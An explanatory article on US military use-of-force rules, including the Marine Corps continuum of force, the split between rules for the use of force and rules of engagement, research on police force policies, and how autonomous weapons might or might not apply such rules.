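# Military use-of-force continua and lethal force by autonomous systems

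## What rules tell a soldier when force is allowed, and what is an autonomous weapon?

A use-of-force continuum, or continuum of force, matches levels of a person's behaviour to the levels of force that a guard, police officer or soldier may use in response, from a spoken command to a shot. The idea comes from US police training, and the US military adopted it for its own guards and military police. Soldiers in combat follow other rules. Armies have also fielded weapons that can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike, but nearly all existing rules were written for people to follow.

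What a soldier may do can depend more on which rules apply than on what happens. Suppose a car approaches the gate of a military base in the United States and fails to slow down, and the gate is guarded by a military police officer with a pistol. The Department of Defense's *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016) limits the officer's choices. The officer may not fire a warning shot, because the department bans them on US soil (with an exception for shots over water in defence of Navy ships and piers). The officer also may not shoot merely to disable the car if it threatens nobody. The officer may fire at someone in the car only with reason to believe that this person poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Even then, the shots must be a reasonable way to avert the danger, and the gain in public safety must seem to outweigh the risk of a crash, a ricochet or return fire. The officer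 must shout a warning first if there is time to do so without adding unreasonably to the danger.

If the same car approaches a military checkpoint in a war zone at the same speed, the soldiers may work through an escalation of force, a sequence of warnings and increasingly forceful measures that helps them find out what the driver intends. A driver who keeps coming may eventually show hostile intent, which permits lethal fire in self-defence. If the soldiers have identified the driver as a member of the enemy's forces, the law of armed conflict generally lets them attack without waiting for a threatening act.

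### Force, deadly force and threat

The Department of Defense defines force broadly, as physical presence, action or strength that compels another person to do something or refrain from it. By that definition, a guard who steps into the road and stands there is already using force.

Deadly force, also called lethal force, is force that causes death or serious bodily harm, or that the user knows or should know creates a substantial risk of either. This definition comes from the U.S. Marine Corps' *Arming of Law Enforcement and Security Personnel and the Use of Force* (2013), better known as Marine Corps Order 5500.6H. Serious bodily harm includes extreme pain, lasting disfigurement and long-term loss of the use of a limb, so a baton blow to the head can be deadly force even if nobody dies. The definition is awkward to apply to a machine because it depends partly on what the user knows or should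 know.

Less-lethal force is force less likely to kill or seriously injure, such as holds, pepper spray, batons and electric stun devices. The word "less" is deliberate, since even weapons sold as non-lethal can cause severe injury or death. The Department of Defense warns of this risk and requires personnel who use such weapons to provide or arrange any medical care the target needs.

US rules most often allow deadly force in response to a threat, which may be a hostile act or hostile intent. The Marine Corps defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property under their protection, including force that obstructs a mission. Hostile intent is the imminent threat of such force. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. The person deciding must weigh all the facts known at the time, and someone who is able to do serious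 harm and shows the intent to do it may already be an imminent threat. The Department of Defense gives the example of a person who runs for cover carrying a weapon but is not then pointing it at anyone.

### Two sets of rules

The officer at the base works under rules for the use of force (RUF), the US rules for guarding, policing and support to civil authorities. Under RUF, force is a response to what a person does. The soldiers at the checkpoint work under rules of engagement (ROE), orders from a military authority on when and within what limits US forces may start or continue combat.

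In June 2005 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, issued the standing rules of engagement (ROE) and the standing rules for the use of force (RUF) in a single instruction. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for Army lawyers, still treated that version as current. The Pentagon supplements the standing RUF with its directive on armed guards, each service adds its own orders, and local commanders can add procedures that suit their base. Commanders also receive or write further ROE for particular missions. Ordinary troops seldom read any of these rules in full and instead carry a short version, often on a pocket card.

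Neither Order 5500.6H nor the Pentagon's directive on armed guards covers personnel in operations under rules of engagement (ROE). In the comparison that closes Order 5500.6H, the Marine Corps determines which rules apply mainly by the duty a person is performing, and then by place. This division does not match the line between home and abroad or between peace and war.

| Duty | Rules that normally apply |
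|---|---|
| Policing and security at US military installations, anywhere in the world | RUF |
| Support to civil authorities in the United States | RUF |
| Protecting forces against terrorism, inside US territory | RUF |
| Protecting forces against terrorism, outside US territory | ROE |
| Defending US territory on land | RUF |
| Defending US territory in the air or at sea | ROE |
| Combat and other military operations abroad | ROE |

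The Secretary of Defense can direct otherwise, and the law of a host country can narrow what American guards may do there. Oddly, a Marine on ordinary security duty at an overseas base falls under RUF, while a Marine at the same base whose job is protection against terrorist attack falls under ROE. Both sets of rules allow self-defence. The Marine Corps treats it as an inherent right for both guards and fighting forces, although a commander may limit how individual members of a unit exercise it.

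### The police model behind the continuum

The continuum belongs on the RUF side of the line. Its civilian form is easy to find. The National Institute of Justice's *The Use-of-Force Continuum* (2009), a page from the research arm of the US Justice Department, sets out a typical police version in five steps:

1. The officer is present, and that alone may settle things.
2. The officer speaks, calmly to begin with and then in short commands such as "Stop".
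3. The officer uses bare hands, which covers holds and joint locks as well as punches and kicks.
4. The officer uses a less-lethal weapon: a baton, a chemical spray, an electric stun device.
5. The officer uses a firearm or other deadly weapon, and only against someone who poses a serious threat to the officer or another person.

An officer is supposed to choose the level that fits the situation, and may move from one to another within seconds.

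The military texts still show their origins in police guidance. The Department of Defense defines "scaled use of force" as an escalating series of actions to resolve a situation, which is nearly the National Institute of Justice's wording, and the Department's list of examples begins with "officer presence". The Department also takes its meaning of "reasonable" from *Graham v. Connor*, the 1989 Supreme Court decision that set the constitutional standard for judging force by police. However, the Institute counts an officer's presence as no force at all, whereas the Department's definition of force includes it.

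More importantly, the Marine Corps chart covers the subject's conduct as well as the response, while the Institute's five steps for police describe only what the officer does. The chart pairs five levels of conduct, from cooperation to an attack that could kill, with five levels of response. The conduct column is headed "Reasonable Perception", so a guard responds to the behaviour as the guard reasonably perceives it, and can be wrong about the driver's intentions and still be within the rules.

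### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on the subject, essentially defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. In June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the policy within 90 days. Other governments and experts define the term differently.

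Autonomous weapons are defined by their function, regardless of their shape or how sophisticated their software is. The Turkish outlet Anews, covering arms talks in Geneva in November 2026, pointed out that some use no artificial intelligence. With any autonomous weapon, the person who activates it may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where.

CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence that includes finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition to the target. A machine can do all of this without being autonomous under the Department of Defense's definition, provided that a person selects the target. Under that definition, an operator can select an individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of target is too general. If an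 operator sends a weapon to find and destroy any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects the target and therefore counts as autonomous.

The same policy excludes mines but covers non-lethal force, so it would also apply to an armed machine that selected on its own which people to spray with a chemical irritant.

People often describe a human who approves each engagement as being *in* the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) counts "fire and forget" missiles as weapons with a human in the loop. The operator chooses the target and launches the missile, which then guides itself to the target, so being in the loop does not require control all the way to impact.

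When a human is *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Warships have used such weapons for decades. One is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a sailor to approve every burst. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) lists Phalanx and the Aegis ship-defence system among the autonomous defences that the United States has long had in service.

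When a human is *out of* the loop, nobody approves the engagement or supervises it with the power to intervene. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, searches for and destroys enemy radar transmitters. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Noah Tan, calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

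These labels describe how a weapon is used at least as much as the weapon itself. Tan's article gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive explained that the operator makes the final call on each target, a procedure that puts the human in the loop. US policy requires weapons to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop, because a person who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously can satisfy the policy.

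Remotely piloted drones are a different matter, although news reports often run them together with autonomous weapons. The pilot may sit on another continent, but if the pilot controls the aircraft and decides whom to strike, the drone is no more autonomous than a rifle. (A drone can of course carry autonomous functions too, as the Altius does.)

Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, since a person still has to accept the recommendation and somebody or something else has to fire. The Pentagon relies on this distinction. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report published by NDTV, an official insisted that the department's AI does not select or strike targets. The distinction may not last. The same report describes a revised US targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and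 people monitor them, and *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the software that chooses targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

### Reading a person

Phalanx tracks fast-moving objects on radar and Harpy homes in on transmissions, so neither has to judge anyone's intent. A soldier applying the continuum of force does. The officer at the gate has a few seconds to observe the car's speed, the driver's response to a shout and perhaps the driver's face. From this the officer must judge whether the driver is confused, defiant or attacking, and must revise that judgement if the car brakes. An autonomous weapon applying the continuum would have to make the same judgements.

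The Marine Corps already has rules for one non-human user of force, the military working dog. Before releasing a dog to attack, the handler must be sure that it will stop on command and that it has identified the same target as the handler. The Marine Corps forbids releasing a dog into a crowd or when no suspect is in sight, and the handler must call the dog off as soon as the suspect stops or gives any sign of surrender. An autonomous weapon could perhaps be trained to stop on command, but it could not meet the rule about the target, because no handler has chosen one.

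## How does the Marine Corps continuum of force work?

A guard using the Marine Corps chart decides which row describes the person in front of them, then reads the permitted response from the other column. Order 5500.6H supplements the chart with several pages of examples and advice to instructors, which require a guard to judge far more than the chart alone would.

The U.S. Marine Corps issued the order in August 2011. Two years later it published Change 1, which replaced the definitions and the main rules on deadly force but did not change the pages on the five levels. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCO 5500.6H w/ CH-1* (2013), the order's entry in the service's online library, still listed the order as current in July 2026.

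### The five levels

| Level | What the person does | Response | Teaching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant (cooperative) | Obeys instructions | Verbal commands | An overbearing guard can provoke resistance |
| Resistant (passive) | Refuses to obey, but puts nobody in apparent physical danger | Contact controls | A refusal does not always call for physical force |
| Resistant (active) | Pulls away, struggles, shouts, flees or locks themselves in a car | Compliance techniques | Punches, kicks and baton strikes are excessive here |
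| Assaultive (bodily harm) | Hits, kicks, wrestles or bites, without a weapon | Defensive tactics | The guard must stop the attack quickly but avoid baton blows to the head |
| Assaultive (serious bodily harm or death) | Attacks in a way that will kill or seriously injure someone unless a guard stops it at once | Deadly force | The guard must reasonably believe that death or serious injury will otherwise follow |

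The lowest level of the continuum covers people who are compliant, as the U.S. Marine Corps expects most people to be. For example, a driver who stops at the gate and hands over an identity card needs only simple commands, given with firmness, courtesy and tact. A guard who bullies this driver violates the continuum even without touching him, because the driver may start to resist and the guard may then have to use force that could have been avoided.

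If the driver sits there and refuses to get out, the guard has met passive resistance. The guard responds with a contact control, which despite its name does not involve physical force. The guard may repeat the command more forcefully, warn the driver of the consequences, call for help, or use stance and position to intimidate. The Marine Corps calls these techniques a bridge between talking and physical force. One reason it gives for using them is that most complaints of excessive force come from encounters in which someone used physical force too early. However, elsewhere in the order, the Marine Corps allows less-lethal force against a person who passively resists a lawful arrest, if the alternatives have failed or are not available.

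Active resistance includes pulling away, shouting, "fighting words", running off and locking the car doors, none of which is an attack. When talking and contact controls fail, the guard may turn to physical compliance techniques, including empty-hand holds, holds that use a baton for leverage, and pepper spray in the face. An electric stun device comes after spray and before baton strikes, on the border between this level and the one above it. A guard may use a baton to strengthen a hold on someone who is only resisting, but swinging it at them is excessive force.

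At the fourth level, the person attacks or is about to attack, without showing a weapon. The guard may respond with blocks, punches, baton strikes or a working dog, even before being hit. The right amount of force depends on the attacker. The Marine Corps compares a drunken, combative adolescent with a combat-trained Marine who is determined to escape. Both are at this level, but the Marine justifies more force because he puts the guard in much greater danger.

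The fifth level, the rarest, covers any attack with a firearm and any close-quarters fight in which someone has drawn a blade. The Marine Corps also warns guards not to underestimate pipes, chains or hazardous materials. Some unarmed attacks belong to this level too, because an attacker's ferocity or fighting skill could justify deadly force. A flurry of punches could therefore fall under either of the two assaultive levels, and the guard has to choose between them by predicting how badly someone is about to be hurt.

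The chart has no row for drawing a pistol and pointing it at someone, a common action that goes well beyond a command but is not deadly force. The Marine Corps covers this in its standard instructions instead, which let guards draw when deadly force is imminent, to apprehend someone they believe to be armed or dangerous, or to gain control of a dangerous situation. Police and security personnel must then file a use-of-force report, even if nobody fires.

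### Opportunity, intent and capability

Before using deadly force, a guard must reasonably believe that an aggressor has the opportunity, intent and capability to inflict serious bodily harm. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches this test with the acronym OIC. The Corps does not define the three words, but their ordinary meanings fit its example. Capability is having the means to do serious harm, such as a weapon or unusual strength. Opportunity is being in a position to use those means. Intent is the aim of using them, which a guard can only infer from what the person says and does.

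In the example, an isolated man brandishes a knife 70 feet (about 21 metres) away. He has the capability, and waving the knife is some evidence of intent. He lacks the opportunity, because he cannot cut the guard from there and his isolation suggests that no bystander is within reach either. The guard should watch him closely but may not shoot.

Then the man charges and begins slashing at very close range. Now he has all three, and deadly force is appropriate.

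In an alternative ending, the man drops the knife and gives up. He may be closer to the guard than he was at the start, but he no longer has the means to attack and apparently no longer intends to. Deadly force is no longer appropriate because the threat has ended and the guard can control him with less force.

The example leaves out the hardest part, which is the charge. A running man covers 70 feet in roughly four seconds, and at some point in that run he gains the opportunity to kill. The Marine Corps doesn't give a distance at which this happens. A fixed distance would probably be wrong in many cases, because the right one depends on obstacles, the man's speed and the guard's chance of retreating. If the man had a rifle instead of a knife, he would have had the opportunity from the beginning.

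The OIC test also doesn't fully match the other rules. The Marine Corps' general definition of an imminent threat includes capability and intent but not opportunity, so under that definition alone the man with the knife might count as an imminent threat while still 70 feet away. The Department of Defense accepts that someone running to a place where a guard has reason to believe there is a weapon may pose an imminent danger, even though that person may not yet have the capability. In describing the two assaultive levels, the Marine Corps authorises deadly force when guards "genuinely fear" imminent death or serious injury. That wording covers fear that is genuine but unreasonable, which the OIC test excludes by requiring a reasonable belief.

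### When a guard may use deadly force

The chart covers only what a person does to other people. A separate list in Change 1 sets out the circumstances in which the U.S. Marine Corps authorises deadly force, and some of them concern property:

1. **Self-defence.** Someone poses an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm to the guard or to other Department of Defense personnel nearby.
2. **Defence of others.** The guard protects people from outside the department, when this relates directly to the guard's assigned activity or mission.
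3. **Assets vital to national security.** The guard prevents their actual theft or sabotage. The President designates these assets, which can include nuclear command facilities and areas that hold sensitive codes.
4. **Inherently dangerous property.** The guard prevents the actual theft or sabotage of things such as portable missiles, explosives and ammunition.
5. **National critical infrastructure.** The guard prevents the sabotage or destruction of public utilities or similar facilities that the President has designated.
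6. **Serious offences against people.** The guard prevents a crime that involves an imminent threat of death or serious harm, such as murder or armed robbery.
7. **Arrest.** The guard has probable cause to believe that a person has committed a serious offence, and the person also poses an imminent threat of death or serious harm.
8. **Escape.** The guard prevents the escape of a prisoner who meets much the same two conditions.

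In every case, a guard may fire only if lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be used, and must first give a spoken warning if possible. The guard must shoot to make the person unable to continue, except when firing a warning shot, which the Marine Corps permits only to protect naval vessels, or overseas with specific authorisation.

The property cases do not fit the five levels well. Suppose a thief runs from a storage bunker with a portable missile and attacks nobody. On the chart, the thief is an active resister, and the matching response is a hold or pepper spray. On the list, the guard may shoot if that reasonably appears necessary to stop the theft. The Marine Corps reconciles the two through its definition of inherently dangerous property, which covers only things that would create an imminent threat of death or serious harm in the wrong hands. Commanders must classify such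 property in writing, and the guard has to know what the thief is carrying. The guard normally could not use deadly force against a thief who behaved the same way but took a laptop.

The list has also changed since 2011. The original text allowed guards to use deadly force to arrest a person when they had probable cause to believe that the person had committed a serious offence, and it did not separately require that the person still be dangerous. Change 1 added that requirement but did not replace the page of the sample acknowledgement form that covers arrest. The form in the current order therefore still has the older, more permissive wording, and a guard who relies on it could learn the outdated rule.

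### Why the chart is not a ladder

Guards do not have to work through the levels of force in sequence, although the printed chart, with verbal commands at the bottom and deadly force at the top, is easy to read that way. The U.S. Marine Corps rejects that reading in both the procedures and the training guide of the order. In the training guide, it adds that military police who face an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm may respond immediately with deadly force, so a guard who meets a gunman does not have to try pepper spray first.

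This does not conflict with the rule that deadly force is a last resort. The rule requires either that lesser means have failed or that the guard cannot reasonably use them. In the second case, the guard need not have tried lesser means but must judge, possibly in an instant, what would happen if they were tried.

The threat can rise and fall several times during an encounter, so a ladder, which suggests movement in one direction, is also a poor comparison. According to the Marine Corps, the threat changes in direct response to what the guard does or fails to do. The overbearing guard at the first level is one example, and a guard who keeps a baton raised after the driver has stopped struggling could be another. When time and circumstances permit, the guard should warn the person and give them a chance to withdraw or stop.

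The responses in the right column therefore partly shape the behaviour in the left column. Research on civilian police also suggests that force affects what happens next, but disagrees about the direction. *Assessing Police Use of Force Policy and Outcomes* (Terrill, Paoline and Ingram, 2011) reviews two earlier analyses. Alpert and Dunham (2004) used official records from Miami-Dade and reported that pre-emptive force seemed effective and reduced the number of incidents involving force overall. Terrill (2001) used observers' records of police encounters in Indianapolis and St. Petersburg and found that pre-emptive force led to more force later in the encounter. An instructor therefore cannot safely promise a guard that early force will calm an encounter, or that it will always make it worse.

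### Graham v. Connor and the case against continua

The main legal challenge to the continuum comes from a case that began in 1984, when Dethorne Graham, a diabetic man in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue, hurried out and got back into the car. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped them. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham and dismissed his explanation, and he suffered a broken foot and other injuries. Connor released him after learning that nothing had happened in the shop.

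Graham sued, and in 1989 the Supreme Court used his case to set the test for such claims. Under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable seizures, the force must be objectively reasonable given the facts and circumstances. The officer's intentions, good or bad, do not affect whether the force was constitutional. Judges must take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. They should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether the person resisted or tried to flee. The Court did not rank responses or say which weapon goes with which behaviour. It left the lower courts to decide whether the officers had treated Graham reasonably.

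The Department of Defense applies a similar standard to its own guards. They must use a reasonable amount of force, judged by "the totality of the circumstances" that led to the need for force. Those circumstances could include almost anything relevant, such as the person's size, the light, the number of people present or an earlier warning. The department's directive is newer than the Marine Corps order, which still refers to the 2011 version that the department replaced in 2016. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the department, now called the Department of War, still included the 2016 directive in August 2026.

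The Department of Defense's rules mostly agree with the Marine Corps's but are less specific. The Marine Corps lists passive and active resisters in separate rows, with separate responses. The department permits less than deadly force, when reasonable, to overcome "active or passive resistance", and the amount depends on the circumstances. The Marine Corps authorises deadly force in eight listed circumstances. The department introduces a similar list with "including, but not limited to", so other circumstances may also qualify. It also lets the services restrict deadly force further, within limits, so the Marine Corps may be stricter than the department.

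Several writers on police training argued in the 2000s that a force continuum is an unnecessary extra set of rules if the legal test is reasonableness. Terrill and colleagues summarised their objections, one of which is that a continuum hampers decisions. Petrowski argued in 2002 that it gives officers a mechanical procedure when they should be assessing the threat. An officer who searches for the correct level of force, or feels bound to start at the lowest, may react too late.

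Another objection is about legal liability. A continuum can be stricter than the Constitution, so an officer can use lawful force and still break the department's policy. The critics feared that lawyers would use a missed step against officers and their departments in court. One answer is to treat breaches of policy separately from breaches of the law. *Police Use of Force Policies Across America* (Sutton and Dahir, 2025) describes how the police department in Arlington does this. A breach of policy leads only to discipline within the department, while a breach of the law can lead to court. A lawyer could still mention the policy, but the separation makes clear that the department meant to ask for more than the legal minimum.

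Another objection is that a continuum may rank types of force in the wrong order. It assumes that each type is more severe than the one below it and that officers' responses rise in step with resistance. Mourtgos, Adams and Baty (2021) tested this in *Challenging the Ordinality of Police Use-of-Force Policy*, using a year of records from one municipal department, and found that the ranking did not hold there. Evidence from a single department is thin, but the problem is plausible because many policies rank wrestling below stun devices, even though wrestling can break bones.

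Some departments responded by redrawing the chart. Terrill and colleagues describe the Colorado Springs version, which shows an officer in the middle of a wheel with the force options arranged around the edge in no particular order. Deadly force appears next to soft holds so that officers will not think in steps. But the accompanying written policy still lists resistance in order of severity and links it to suitable types of force.

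### What studies of police policies found

Terrill and colleagues mailed a survey to a random sample of US police agencies, chosen to represent different sizes and types. (Sutton and Dahir put the sample at more than 1,000.) Over 80 percent of the agencies that replied still used some kind of continuum. Of those, 73 percent used a straight-line design, about 10 percent a grid and another 10 percent a wheel. Terrill and Paoline reported the results in the journal article *Examining Less Lethal Force Policy and the Force Continuum* (2013) and concluded that police had no commonly accepted continuum.

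Departments disagreed about much more than how to draw the continuum. The researchers found 123 ways of ordering types of force, with three to nine levels, and 23 ways of ordering resistance. Even among departments that explicitly matched force to resistance, only 20 percent used the most common scheme.

Agencies disagreed most about where to rank chemical spray and stun devices. About 30 percent ranked spray with painful holds, another 30 percent with punches and other hard hand tactics, and just over a third with batons. Nearly 60 percent ranked stun devices with batons, about a quarter with hard hand tactics, 13 percent with painful holds, and 2 percent with deadly force. The Marine Corps puts the stun device after spray and before baton strikes, which is one of many possible orderings.

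The medical evidence did not settle the matter either. In their review of earlier research, Terrill and colleagues reported fair agreement that pepper spray often works and seldom causes lasting injury. Stun devices looked less certain. One study of two agencies found that they reduced injuries to officers and suspects in the first agency and made no difference in the second. Amnesty International had meanwhile counted 74 people who died over three years after a shock from a Taser. (A death after a shock is not necessarily a death from it, but a department could reasonably worry about the number.)

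For the second part of the project, the researchers compared eight cities with different policies. They collected two years of records on force, complaints and lawsuits in each city, surveyed patrol officers, and interviewed managers. Then they ranked the cities on several outcomes. No policy won:

| City | Design | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus | List of eight levels of force, with no link to resistance | Least force relative to resistance; fewest officer injuries | Second-highest rate of complaints |
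| St. Petersburg | Grid that matches force to resistance | Fewest injuries to citizens; lowest rate of complaints | Officers rated it the least useful policy |
| Colorado Springs | Wheel | Least force relative to workload | Highest rate of complaints |
| Knoxville | Five levels of resistance beside five levels of force | Officers rated it the most useful policy; second-least force relative to resistance | Most officer injuries; second-most injuries to citizens |

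Knoxville is the most relevant of these to the Marine Corps because its chart is similar. It runs from compliant through passive, active and aggressive behaviour to an assaultive or deadly attack, and the responses end in defensive techniques and deadly force. However, Knoxville allowed painful holds against passive resisters, while the Marine Corps chart prescribes contact controls. Still, Knoxville's officers were the happiest with their policy but also the most often hurt, which is a reason not to judge a chart by how well officers like it.

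The researchers tried to choose comparable cities, but the eight still differed in training, supervision and crime as well as in policy, so the charts should not be credited or blamed for all of this. More importantly, all eight used some kind of continuum, so the comparison cannot show whether a department would do better without one, which is what the critics wanted to know.

The evidence is better for the narrower claim that strict policies restrain officers. In *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (2017), Terrill and Paoline examined 3,340 incidents from three agencies whose policies varied in strictness. Officers under the most restrictive policy used force less readily than those under more permissive ones. Earlier research had found that stricter policies also reduced police shootings. Because the 2017 study covered only three agencies, something other than policy could explain part of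 the difference. But its results agree with the older findings, and they make it hard to argue that written limits have no effect.

The strongest defence of a chart like the Marine Corps' is that written restrictions, such as its limit on punches and baton strikes at the third level, seem to matter. However, a department could impose the same limit without a chart, and a permissive chart might not restrain anyone.

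Many cities' police policies have since become stricter than *Graham*. Sutton and Dahir studied the policies of the 100 largest US cities up to 2023 and found that 48 percent required force to be necessary in some sense, a higher bar than reasonableness. Some 79 percent required officers to attempt de-escalation first, and 54 percent treated deadly force as a last resort. They checked each policy for 22 features, but not for a continuum, so we cannot tell from their figures how many cities still had one.

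Their review also cites Obasogie and Newman, who read the policies of the 75 largest cities. Every policy mentioned reasonableness, but only 31 percent told officers to exhaust alternatives before using force. Obasogie and Newman argued that departments were largely copying an ambiguous constitutional standard and giving officers little guidance. A department that replaces its continuum with only the word "reasonable" is open to the same criticism.

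### Rules, standards and software

The dispute over continua reflects an old legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, attaches a fixed consequence to facts that people can identify in advance. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves somebody to work out what the law requires in each case. Rules are easier to predict and check, but they produce bad results in situations their writers did not foresee. Standards can fit unusual situations, but two careful people may apply the same one differently.

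On its face, the Marine Corps chart is a rule. A programmer could store it as a table with five rows, and a computer would never forget a row or choose the wrong response out of anger. An inspector could test every entry before anyone switched on the machine. Nobody could test a "totality of the circumstances" standard this way, because there is no complete list of circumstances.

Someone or something must decide that a person is actively resisting before the table can be used, and that includes reading temper and intent. The table's two columns are headed "Reasonable Perception" and "Reasonable Response", so the standard from *Graham* applies to both the judgment of the person's behavior and the choice of response. The table also gives only a type of response. It does not specify how hard to strike a drunken teenager or whether there is still time for a warning. Software would do the look-up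 perfectly, but human guards find that part easy.

A shooting in Florida shows how much the choice of force depends on how the threat is described. In May 2024 a sheriff's deputy went to the home of Roger Fortson, a US airman. As Sutton and Dahir recount, Fortson opened his front door with a legally owned gun at his side, and the deputy shot him dead within three seconds. The sheriff's office concluded that the force was not objectively reasonable and dismissed the deputy, whom prosecutors later charged with manslaughter. If a programmer had written "person with a gun at close range" into the top row of a table, the table would have returned deadly force. Fortson had the capability and the opportunity, but a gun held at his side in his own doorway was poor evidence of intent.

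The programmer could add an exception for guns that point at the floor. That would help in Fortson's case but could fail in the next one, since a person can raise a gun in a fraction of a second. More exceptions could follow for doorways, people who have just woken up, and people who do not hear the command. Each would improve the table slightly but make it harder to inspect, and the table would start to resemble the standard it was supposed to replace.

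Designers can also write rules that are deliberately stricter than the standard. The Marine Corps, for example, forbids baton strikes against someone who is only resisting, even though a court might find a particular strike reasonable. A machine's makers could likewise forbid it to use deadly force to protect property, or to fire at anyone who has not already fired. Such rules are easy to state, although the second would still require the machine to identify who fired. They would also prevent the machine from using deadly force in some cases where a guard could lawfully have used it to save a life.

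The U.S. Marine Corps requires armed personnel to do more than memorise the list of circumstances that permit deadly force. They must demonstrate their knowledge in written tests and practical scenarios, and the recommended training includes exercises in which they have to decide quickly whether to shoot. By the same standard, a programmer who showed that a machine contained the correct table would still have to show that the machine could apply it in practical scenarios.

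## When does war remove the duty to use the least force?

The Marine Corps chart stops applying when a Marine moves from guard duty to an operation under rules of engagement (ROE). *MCO 5500.6H* (2011) originally exempted only Marines in combat operations outside US territory. A 2013 change extended the exemption to any military operation under the standing ROE or under ROE written for a particular mission. This covers much more than combat, since US forces also work under ROE when they evacuate civilians from a foreign city or hand out food after an earthquake.

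The right to kill as soldiers do in war comes from the law of armed conflict, which applies only during an armed conflict and allows attacks only on certain people. In all other cases, human rights law still requires soldiers to use no more force than they need. A Marine who stops using the use-of-force continuum therefore does not automatically gain the right to kill as soldiers do in war.

Combat troops can also come under the police rules. The standing rules for the use of force (RUF) applied to an infantry battalion that the Pentagon sent to Los Angeles in 2025 during protests over immigration enforcement. Rachel VanLandingham, a former military lawyer, told Task & Purpose that troops on such duty must follow the same Fourth Amendment law as police.

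### Two bodies of law

Gary Corn, a US Army lawyer who had worked on a draft revision of the standing ROE, compares the two bodies of law in detail in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (2016). He traces most of the differences to opposite assumptions. Human rights law presumes that people are harmless until their conduct shows otherwise, whereas the law of armed conflict presumes that every member of an enemy force adds to the threat it poses, whatever that member is doing.

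| Question | Human rights law | Law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may a soldier kill? | Only a person whose own conduct makes it necessary | Enemy fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities |
| When? | As a last resort, normally against an imminent threat to life | As a first resort |
| Must the soldier warn the target? | Yes, unless a warning would be dangerous or pointless | No |
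| What does proportionality compare? | The threat, with the harm to the target and to bystanders | The military advantage, with the harm to civilians |
| Whom do precautions protect? | Everyone, including the target | Civilians |
| When must the soldier stop? | When the threat ends | When the fighter is hors de combat |

The best-known short statement of the human rights standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). Governments are supposed to take it into account in their laws and practice, though it is not a treaty. Principle 9 restricts firearms to a few situations, such as defence against an imminent threat of death or serious injury and the arrest of someone who poses such a danger. Even then, officers may fire only if milder means are insufficient, and may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Under Principle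 10, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to react, unless that would endanger someone or clearly be pointless. The principles also apply to soldiers who exercise police powers, and a public emergency does not excuse departing from them.

This standard is stricter than the US rules for guards in two respects. In human rights law, "imminent" generally means immediate, while the US rules do not require immediacy. Principle 9 also has no separate provision for protecting property, so a Marine who shoots a thief to keep him from taking a portable missile would have to justify the shot by the danger to life. Corn considers it uncertain at best whether a state may ever kill to protect anything other than life.

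In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights applied this standard to decisions made before a shooting as well as to the shooting itself. In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Their superiors had told them that a car bomb was in place, that any of the three could set it off by pressing a button, and that the suspects would probably do so if challenged. The soldiers fired when the suspects made what looked like sudden hand movements, hitting one suspect with sixteen bullets. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb.

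The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot, and it did not find that their actions in themselves violated the right to life. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated that right in how it planned and controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects cross the border when they could have arrested them there. A soldier who glanced at the car only suspected a bomb, but the soldiers who fired heard that there definitely was one. Those who fired had also trained to keep shooting until the suspect was dead, which left no margin for error in the intelligence.

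If a machine had fired those shots, the state could hardly have used honest belief as a defence. The court would have had to examine what information people had given the machine, how certain they had made that information appear, and what they had set the machine to do once it opened fire. These are mostly the points on which the United Kingdom lost.

The right not to be killed arbitrarily still applies in wartime, but the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the law of armed conflict then determines what counts as arbitrary. Under that law, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who is eating, sleeping or retreating, without first giving a warning or trying less force.

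Most of the limits on attacking an enemy combatant protect other people and give no weight to the combatant's own life. If an enemy sniper is firing from the roof of a block of flats, the principle of distinction allows the commander to attack the sniper but not the families below. Proportionality forbids bombing the building if the expected harm to those families would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage of removing one sniper. The commander must also take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to check that the figure on the roof is a sniper, choosing a method that spares the families as far as possible, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

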